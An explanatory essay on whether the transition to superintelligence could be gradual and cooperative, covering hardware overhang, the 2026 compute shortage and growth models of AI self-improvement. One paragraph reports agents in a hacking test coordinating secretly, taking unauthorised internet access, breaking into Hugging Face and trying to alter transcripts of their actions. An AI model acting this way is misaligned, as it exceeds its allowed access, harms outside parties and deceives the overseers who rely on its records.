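# Hardware Overhang, Cooperation and a Gradual Transition to Superintelligence

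## What a gradual, cooperative transition would mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet, but many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build human-level AI within the next decade. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff, and researchers disagree about how long it would take. A gradual takeoff would take years and leave time to react, while a fast one would take days to months. The question is whether anyone could make the takeoff gradual, and whether rival companies and states could do so together.

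Definitions of superintelligence and of a fast takeoff vary enough to cause false disagreements. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A machine could beat every individual scientist alive and still fall short of that threshold, so a takeoff that ends there lasts longer than one that ends at the definition above. On speed, the reference entry *AI Takeoff* counts anything from minutes to months as a "hard" takeoff, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reserved "fast" for minutes, hours or days and called months or years "moderate".

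Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Genewein and colleagues break its growth into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, developers spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms reach the same result with about a third of the operations. Multiplied together, these factors make "effective compute" grow 11.25 times a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate of algorithmic progress, a data centre that received no new chips would still do about three times as much useful work each year as the year before.

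As of December 2026, AI systems do a growing share of skilled technical work, including AI research. Genewein and colleagues mention one project in which AI autonomously found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, and that the share of research and development work there that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

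### Why speed matters

If AI does more of the research that produces better AI, each advance could speed up the next. Chan and colleagues consider a tenfold increase in pace, at which a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. During a year-long parliamentary inquiry, AI would then make a decade's worth of progress at today's rate, so the inquiry would report on a different kind of system from the one it began with.

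AI safety work may not speed up by the same factor as capabilities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects self-improvement to make capabilities grow faster relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. Self-improvement would also make the jumps between successive models larger, removing the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

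Chan and colleagues describe an incident from the summer of 2026 that illustrates the value of that chance. OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents began to coordinate over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July, and investigators from two outside research groups published their findings in August. A month is a tolerable wait for such findings at today's pace of progress, but at ten times that pace, AI would make most of a year's progress at today's rate during that month, and a much stronger successor might already have the same fault.

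Some corrections are slow no matter what the software does. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it person by person. Laws and institutions change even more slowly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, such as what to do about new weapons of mass destruction or whether digital beings have rights. They also argue that people cannot always leave such decisions to later and wiser AI, because some will arise before that AI is available.

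Faster progress can also widen the gap between competitors. If the leader's pace rises tenfold before the follower's does, a three-month lead grows from three months of progress at today's pace to two and a half years' worth. Ord expects this to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Slowing down also has drawbacks. It could delay medical cures by years or decades. Chan and colleagues want governments to have ways of pacing AI research, but they warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

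### Gradual, shared and cooperative are different things

A transition can be slow without being shared or cooperative, though people often talk as though these go together. How quickly AI improves, how many parties are in the lead, and whether those parties compete or cooperate are separate properties.

A transition can be gradual without being cooperative. If two companies release slightly better systems every few months for eight years, and each cuts its safety tests short because the other might release first, they are racing the whole time. Racing means advancing faster than one thinks safe because a rival might get there first. A transition can also be cooperative but abrupt. This would happen if a group of states pooled its chips in a single laboratory under a treaty, and the laboratory's system went from human level to superintelligence in six weeks. The states would be cooperating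 fully, but nobody would have time to react. Pooling might even make the takeoff faster, since the joint laboratory would have more compute than any member had alone.

A gradual takeoff can also leave one party ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued this in a 2019 post titled "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The idea is plausible because, if effective compute grows tenfold a year without accelerating, a developer two years behind has a hundredth of what the leader has. Whether a hundredfold advantage in compute would amount to dominance depends on what the leader can do with it in the physical world.

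The pace of a transition, how widely it is shared and the amount of racing influence one another. Bostrom thought a single dominant project likely if the takeoff was quick, and acknowledged that a slower one would give other projects more time to compete and humanity more time to learn. But an argument that a transition will be slow, shared or free of racing does not establish the other two properties, so someone who wants all three has to secure each of them.

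### What "cooperative singularity" means

"Cooperative singularity" has no standard definition. Here it means a transition to superintelligence in which the leading developers and states advance together under limits that each can check. The limits rule out the six-week treaty laboratory. Each party needs to be able to check them because a developer that cannot see whether its rivals are holding back has much the same reason to race as it would without an agreement.

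In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. Ord shows that AI progress would reach one only if the time needed to build each new generation of AI shrank rapidly towards zero. This condition is harder to meet than recent models suggest, though growth could fall short of it and still be faster than exponential. Genewein and colleagues note that most writers use "singularity" loosely, for whatever a rapid takeoff leads to. The loose sense is the one that matters for cooperation, because knowing that growth will stay finite would not help a government that has six weeks to respond.

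Kaj Sotala wrote in 2012 of a "co-operative explosion", but he meant cooperation between minds within a group, not an agreement between developers to hold back. Employees can find another job if their firm fails, so they look after their own interests even when these conflict with the firm's. The parts of a living cell have no such alternative, because they die when the cell dies. Sotala worried that new technology might produce groups of minds bound together as tightly as the parts of a cell, which would outcompete looser human groups and might not share human values. He thought this was a serious risk even if a fast takeoff turned out to be impossible.

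The other phrase comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that the takeoff had already started and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable", because wonders become routine and people adapt. He proposes first solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This path doesn't require developers to agree on a speed. Altman predicts a mild transition largely because he thinks progress follows one smooth curve. But a smooth curve can still be very steep. The same essay considers AI that does a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. The one-month case would be a fast takeoff by any of the usual definitions.

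If people do not simply adapt, hardware might still keep the transition gradual. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so if each advance in AI needed a great deal more compute, construction time would limit the pace without any agreement. That protection would be weak if a large stock of chips already existed when the decisive software arrived, a situation known as hardware overhang, or if AI could keep improving algorithms on the chips it had. Alternatively, the parties could agree on a pace. Ord mentions limits on how much capabilities may rise in a month and enforced pauses when systems reach given levels. Chan and 21 co-authors, including senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, urge governments to prepare tools for verifying agreements of this kind. An agreement would let the parties choose the speed, which a chip shortage would not, but it would have to hold even when they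 suspected each other of cheating.

### The case that no acceleration is coming

There may be no runaway growth in AI to slow down. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that growth would then keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The main argument is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjustment for inflation. Chipmakers doubled the capacity of their chips about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only through enormous increases in labour and capital, because research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad holds that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in whoever works on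 them, so AI systems doing research would face it too. Over many rounds of self-improvement, even a mild decline in productivity would compound into a severe one.

Bottlenecks further restrict how much a process can speed up. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of it without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad also recalls a well-known 1960 model that projected the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

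The main reply is that ideas do get harder to find, but research effort can grow fast enough to offset this, as it did in chips, where progress continued through an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but AI researchers are software, so each improvement to that software makes the workforce seeking the next one larger or more capable. The pace of progress then depends on whether this workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from the history of three subfields of AI research suggesting that it would once AI does all the work. If no other bottleneck appeared, the tenfold pace would arrive within about a year and a half. They concede that the data are thin and the models stylised, and they call the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent this acceleration.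 For technology at large, the model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes diminishing returns and still yields more than 300 years of ordinary progress in a decade.

Thorstad also challenged believers in the singularity hypothesis to name a measure of performance that rises exponentially. Chess ratings and weather forecasts improve only linearly as compute grows exponentially. One candidate now is the length of the AI research tasks that AI systems can complete. In 2023, the best systems could complete only tasks that were seconds long. Today they complete tasks that take human experts hours to days, perhaps a thousandfold increase in three years. But task length may not measure intelligence in the sense the hypothesis requires.

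The reply depends on full automation, which has not happened. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. For now, this result favours Thorstad's position.

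The sceptical argument is much weaker for short advances. Thorstad accepts that falling productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A tenfold pace that lasted two years and then faded would be consistent with the thesis against sustained growth, but it would still be too fast for any legislature to keep up with. If even a short burst doesn't happen, the transition will be gradual without anyone having arranged it, though it could still be a race.

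## Hardware overhang and the case for an early start

Some researchers and at least one AI company worry about hardware overhang, the stock of chips that might already exist when powerful AI arrives. They therefore argue that the sooner someone builds powerful AI, the slower and safer the transition will be.

### Two meanings of "overhang"

In *Hardware overhang*, the research group AI Impacts uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software. As soon as there is one such system, there are probably many. If the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while. Bostrom used the term similarly in *Superintelligence*, where he gave hardware overhang as one reason a takeoff might be fast.

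Later writers applied the word to training. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly scale up their training runs if they wanted to and governments allowed it. Some of this training overhang exists even without any restriction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. (The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is the usual unit for such counts.) About half of that compute went to research and training. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than the final training of finished models, so it could have trained a considerably larger model by setting experiments aside.

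The term has other meanings too. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports an informal poll of friends in which the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. This definition isn't very useful, because human-level AI would need very little hardware if the software were good enough.

"Overhang" can refer to spare compute for training a model or for running copies of it, and arguments go wrong when they switch between the two. If developers already train on all the compute they can get, there is no training overhang, but the first human-level AI may still not be rare, because the chips that trained it can run many copies. According to a reader's comment on *Cruxes for overhang*, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably took about 10,000 chips to train but can probably run on eight. A developer that trained such a model on all its chips could then use them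 to run 1,250 copies. The gap is wider for larger models, because tripling a model's size multiplies the compute for training by nine and the compute for running it by only three. The larger model would take 90,000 chips to train, and those chips could run 3,750 copies of it.

### How many copies could run at once

The number of copies of an AI system that can run at once is the usable hardware divided by the hardware one copy needs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s, and that the world's stock tripled that year. If the first powerful system needs 10 million H100-equivalents, which would fill most of the world's large data centres, only one copy could run on that stock. If it needs a thousandth of that, about 1,600 copies could run, assuming all the chips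 were usable.

| Usable hardware (H100-equivalents) | Copies, if each needs 10 million | Copies, if each needs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All operating AI chips, end of 2025 (16 million) | 1 | 1,600 |
| After one more year of tripling (48 million) | 4 | 4,800 |
| After two more years of tripling (144 million) | 14 | 14,400 |
| OpenAI's chips alone, end of 2025 (1.7 million) | 0 | 170 |

If a copy needs 10 million chips, no company could run even one without borrowing chips from other companies, and the number of copies would grow only as fast as new data centres were finished. Governments would have a year or two in which only a handful of these systems existed, in known places. If a copy needs 10,000 chips, 1,600 copies could be running within days of the first. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 6,700 people on forty-hour weeks. A single large developer could run 170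 copies on its own. The table assumes that software does not improve, but better algorithms would reduce the hardware needed per copy in both cases.

Today's systems need far less computing power to run than those in either case. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the newest Nvidia chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power. On long tasks, such as those coding agents do, they could produce about 500 million tokens (fragments of words) a second. That is enough for about 14 million simultaneous streams at 35 tokens a second each, roughly the slowest speed that feels acceptable to users. On short requests, the chips could support more than 500 million streams.

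A human-level system might need many streams of text, or much longer reasoning, to do one worker's job. Kimi K2.6 is also smaller than the best closed models. But even if a future system needed a thousand times as much hardware per stream, the same chips could still run 14,000 streams. If human-level AI resembles present language models, there will soon be many copies of the first one.

### Why an early start might be gentler

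The case for an early start goes back to a conference talk in 2010. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, took up a popular forecast of the time: computers will match the human brain cheaply within a few decades, software will follow within another two, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software, since a fast computer does not tell anyone how to write an intelligent program. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow about speed if the critics were right. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised their answer, which rests on four premises:

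1. Hardware gets cheaper year after year, whatever happens in AI research.
2. The software for human-level AI could arrive at almost any date. It depends on rare insights and slow experiments, and extra researchers do little to hasten these.
3. If the software arrives early, the first system will run close to the limit of what its builders can afford, with little hardware left over. If it arrives late, hardware will have far outgrown the needs of one copy.
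4. More hardware makes an AI more effective, because it can run faster, think better or exist in more copies.

So the earlier the software arrives, the slower the takeoff. An early takeoff would at first proceed only as fast as hardware improved, while a late one could be sudden. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth.

If hardware per dollar doubles every two years, a twenty-year delay increases it about a thousandfold, roughly the difference between one copy and 1,600 in the table. At the 2025 growth rate of the world's stock of AI chips, the same increase would take a little over six years.

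The premises are in tension. Sandberg argues that software might come late because research does not scale with headcount, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. But by the same reasoning, 1,600 copies of a human-level researcher would not make research 1,600 times faster. Using the hardware to run copies faster would help more, because a copy that thinks ten times faster gets through ten years of consecutive thought in one, though it would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

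Progress since 2010 has also weakened the idea that software advances independently of hardware. At the time, Sandberg could point out that a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 had not brought a comparable increase in machine intelligence. Developers have since found methods that improve with scale. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely puts the growth in training compute since 2010 at roughly a hundred-millionfold. If progress in software depends largely on hardware, then hardware is less likely to accumulate for years without progress in AI, and the sudden late takeoff that an early start is supposed to avoid is also less likely.

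The claim that an early system would leave little hardware to spare has held up worst. It reflected an assumption, natural in 2010, that only the largest supercomputer could run the first human-level AI. With present methods, training strains a developer's budget, while running the trained system takes a small fraction of the same machines. An early start therefore makes the overhang smaller than it would be later, but still leaves room for thousands of copies.

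Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that an early takeoff is slower. Whether it is also safer depends on how much people lose by having less time to prepare. Someone who gives up five years of preparation to stretch the takeoff from one year to two must think the extra year is worth at least the five they lose. That may be true. AI Impacts considers time near the end more valuable for safety work, because researchers can then study more powerful models and have a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. But nobody has measured how much more valuable that time is, and the case for hurrying depends on it.

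Sandberg considered both speeding up research and slowing down hardware. One option was to remove the obstacles in software sooner, but he presumed this would be very hard, since otherwise somebody would have done it. Another was to speed up research on emulating human brains, which he expected to be limited more by hardware than by insight. He also raised the possibility of deliberately slowing chip improvement, and then asked, "who would want to slow down Moore's law?" The argument favours slower hardware just as much as faster software, which became awkward for the AI company that adopted it.

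### Altman's version and the chip plan

OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems generally smarter than humans. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023) sorted possible futures by whether AGI arrives soon or late and whether the takeoff from it is slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest combination, because an early arrival seemed easier to coordinate and would probably lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". But he expected even a transition that started slowly to go pretty quickly in its final stages.

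A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where the text also appeared, suspected that this was a rationalisation of what Altman wanted to do anyway. The commenter cited the release of ChatGPT, which seemed to have brought AGI closer and made coordination harder.

A year later, in February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Lovely replied that this contradicted the reason Altman had given for hurrying. If a human-level system takes nearly all the compute anyone can get, a shortage of chips limits how fast it can grow afterwards. Making more chips would bring such a system sooner, but would also speed up the takeoff. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise the whole sum, but noted that even 1% would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. *Sam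 Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reports that Altman told critics they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would fail, which does not answer Lovely's objection.

A better answer is that chips sent straight from the factory to AI data centres never lie idle. Developers use them at once to train and run somewhat better systems, and learn from those systems' failures. On this view, the dangerous case is a world with huge numbers of idle or cheap chips and no experience of AI, and a fast build-out avoids it. This is a reasonable case for using chips as soon as they exist, but not for making more of them. If OpenAI had pursued the same research without trying to increase the supply of chips, the takeoff would have started with less hardware, which Altman said he preferred.

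Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and that the company committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple the year before. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI also unveiled Jalapeño, its own chip for running models. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's Friar claims that the chip delivers more output per kilowatt than the commercial systems it was compared with. Greater efficiency benefits customers by lowering running costs, but it also increases the number of copies of a model that a given amount of electricity can support.

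### The shortage of 2026

All this building has left AI companies short of compute. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a third kind of overhang, in factories. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, chipmakers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could shift production to AI. That spare capacity let the supply of AI chips grow much faster than the chip industry as a whole. Demand has since grown faster still, largely because a single request to an AI agent can keep it working for hours. AI companies have tightened usage limits, and the rent on four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, has started to rise sharply.

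Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows roughly tenfold, though it calls these figures highly uncertain. In April, Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that leading developers feared they had bought too little compute, whereas a few months earlier people had been talking about a bubble. The shortage has lasted, with Cawley (2026) reporting in *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* that AI companies were still taking new data-centre space in late November as soon as builders finished it.

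Meanwhile, construction continues at record speed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment this year and over $1 trillion next year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The number of AI copies the world could run is therefore growing faster than its hardware.

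Hardware overhang depends on whether owners can divert chips to a new system, so it can persist through the shortage, when no chips are idle. Companies already divert busy chips whenever they replace an old model with a new one on the same machines. They can also move hardware between rivals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 and the whole of its predecessor, Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents built by Elon Musk's company. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. If a copy of a powerful system needed 10,000 H100-equivalents, Colossus 1 alone would add about thirty copies.

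Much more hardware could change hands in this way. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five best-supplied developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well under half of those in operation. The rest probably served smaller developers, image and audio models, and social media recommendation systems, among other uses. A developer with a far better system could outbid most of these users. Contracts would slow it down, as would older chips poorly suited to the new model, but neither would delay it as long as building a data centre would.

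Busy chips do make the jump smaller when a new system is only a modest improvement. Switching every chip to a system that is 10% more productive than its predecessor adds 10% to the work that AI does. But if the new system can do something its predecessor could not do at all, such as run a research programme unaided, the amount of that work goes from nothing to whatever the world's chips can support. A shortage of compute is therefore reassuring only to the extent that AI improves in small steps. If there is a large step, it will matter little that the chips were already busy, and there will be more of them than in any earlier year.

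The shortage also bears on the argument's oldest premise, that hardware improves independently of AI research. In 2010, people bought chips mainly for other purposes, so faster AI research would not have led manufacturers to make many more. Now the AI industry pays for its own hardware. AI Impacts lists this among the ways AI progress reinforces itself: better systems bring in revenue, revenue attracts investment, and both pay for more compute. A developer that hurries to build advanced AI while hardware is scarce therefore helps to end the scarcity.

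However, the rush to develop AI is using up the spare chip production that AI could expand into. Newman reports a conventional view that by 2030 AI will take most of the world's advanced chip production, after which its supply can't keep growing at the present rate. One analyst expects AI to use 69% of memory-chip production as early as next year. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the existing compute, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require more than doubling investment every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. A powerful system that arrived after that point would have an enormous stock of chips to run on, but the stock would be growing much more slowly than it is today.

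## Whether scarce hardware would slow self-improving AI

A slowdown in the supply of chips would slow AI only if better algorithms could not substitute for more chips. If AI systems can keep improving AI algorithms on existing hardware, progress could accelerate without any new chips, in a software-driven takeoff.

### When doublings speed up

Most attempts to work out whether this could happen start from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much useful work AI does with a given amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

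dA/dt = δ · A^(1−β) · L^λ

Here the constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of A falls by about a fifth each time A doubles.

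While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L is the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run, and this number rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with C·A, where C is the fixed stock of compute, gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if λ is greater than β and slow down if it is smaller.

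Suppose that algorithms are improving threefold a year, or doubling every 7.6 months, when AI takes over the research, and that the AI researchers at first do exactly as much as the humans they replace. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last, so the first four take 7.6, 6.2, 5.0 and 4.1 months. After ten doublings, or just under three years, the algorithms are about a thousand times better. If β is 0.9, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so the first four take 7.6, 9.3, 11.5 and 14.1 months, and the thousandfold improvement takes 19 years.

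Economists call the ratio λ/β the return to research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The return is 2 in the fast example and 0.67 in the slow one, and a return of 1 divides fast cases from slow ones.

### How long one round takes

In the fast example, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 40 months, at which point A would be infinite. Ord attributes this absurd result to the equation's assumption that every improvement feeds back into research instantly. In practice, developers work in rounds, because they have to design, train and test a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

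A finite number of rounds can add only a finite amount, so A can grow without bound in finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. This requires the generation time to fall towards zero fast enough. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they all fit into two years, and even a small fixed gain per round would take A to infinity. Rounds that last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length is infinite.

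Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but such changes would soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. Designing a better method of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, takes months. If generations have a minimum length and each improves software by the same proportion, growth settles into an exponential.

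That exponential could still be very steep. Suppose each round doubles the level of software and no round can take less than a month. The fast example would reach this limit at its eleventh doubling, and from then on software would improve about 4,000-fold a year.

### Whether experiments would run short

AI research uses a great deal of compute as well as labour. Researchers usually can't tell from theory whether a new training method works, so they train models with it and look at the results. A sceptic can accept that AI will supply almost unlimited research labour and still expect progress to stall, because a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

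How much this matters depends on how far labour can replace compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra labour alone adds nothing. Between zero and one, extra labour helps only up to a ceiling, which disappears at one or above. The ceilings below come from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and the middle column follows from the same formula.

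| Elasticity of substitution | Pace of progress with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 13 times | 102 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |

Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing and argued that, at this value, a software-driven takeoff would stall before efficiency rose tenfold.

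Forethought doubts that an elasticity estimated from manufacturing applies to AI research. The industrial studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas a takeoff would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. When eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best instead of its median, their median guess was six times. Forethought also finds a sixfold limit on the speed-up hard to believe, because it would apply even to trillions of superintelligent researchers, who could design far better experiments and stop the unpromising ones early. It considers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 most likely, and puts the chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under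 a year at 10–40%.

The ceilings also depend on how much compute matters to research today. The table gives labour and compute equal weight. At an elasticity of 0.83, raising compute's weight from a half to two-thirds cuts the ceiling from 32 to about 8, while lowering the weight to a third raises the ceiling to 243. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If companies spend on each input in proportion to its importance, this estimate supports the ceiling of about 8.

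Forethought's most important reply is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments then grows with the number of researchers, so compute is no longer a bottleneck. The sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are really informative, and that better algorithms don't allow more of those, because the best model the chips can train improves just as fast. But Forethought points out that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips and the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell.

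Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly, using figures on staff, wages, compute and chip rents at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies shifted towards it so strongly that the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which implies that limited compute would put no ceiling on progress. Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. These experiments have become more expensive relative to wages because the largest models have grown, yet companies have spent a growing share of their money on them. The resulting estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour alone would achieve nothing.

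The two estimates are about as far apart as they could be, and the data aren't enough to choose between them. The data set has 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If that ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

Fixed hardware might also hold AI back by limiting which new algorithms are useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If new algorithms help mainly larger models, AI researchers with no new chips would eventually find improvements they couldn't use. But perhaps researchers looked for methods suited to large scales only because they expected more chips, and would find others if the supply stopped.

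### Estimates from the past year

Published estimates of the return to research fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, based on AI efficiency growing about 2.5-fold and research staff about 2.4-fold each year. The plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52.

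A return just above 1 is enough only if labour meets no bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1 and labour and compute have equal weight, doubling labour alone counts as only half a doubling of research effort. The return would then have to exceed 2, and none of these central figures is that high.

Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI can do every research task. Tasks that still need people slow the rest, so a takeoff also requires the share of work that only humans can do to shrink quickly. This condition looks easier to meet, because the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every four months since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of a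 takeoff. The model also leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments, which could only lower the figure.

Cunningham and colleagues address the question using the productivity gains that developers report. They measure AI progress with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI after a rise of about 16 points, or 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high. But the 15% threshold assumes a return to research of 1. With the figure of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the reported gain would be just enough to meet it.

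They also expect the feedback to strengthen as AI improves, though perhaps only in spurts. For instance, if the code that runs a chip uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency before that source of progress is exhausted.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can make do with fewer experiments, which none of the figures above measures directly. It used eight unpublished research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single H100 chip. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions, and the AI was compared with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, the most efficient of the 20 models tested, matched the best expert's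 score in about 17 hours of computing time instead of 40. That is 2.3 times less, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

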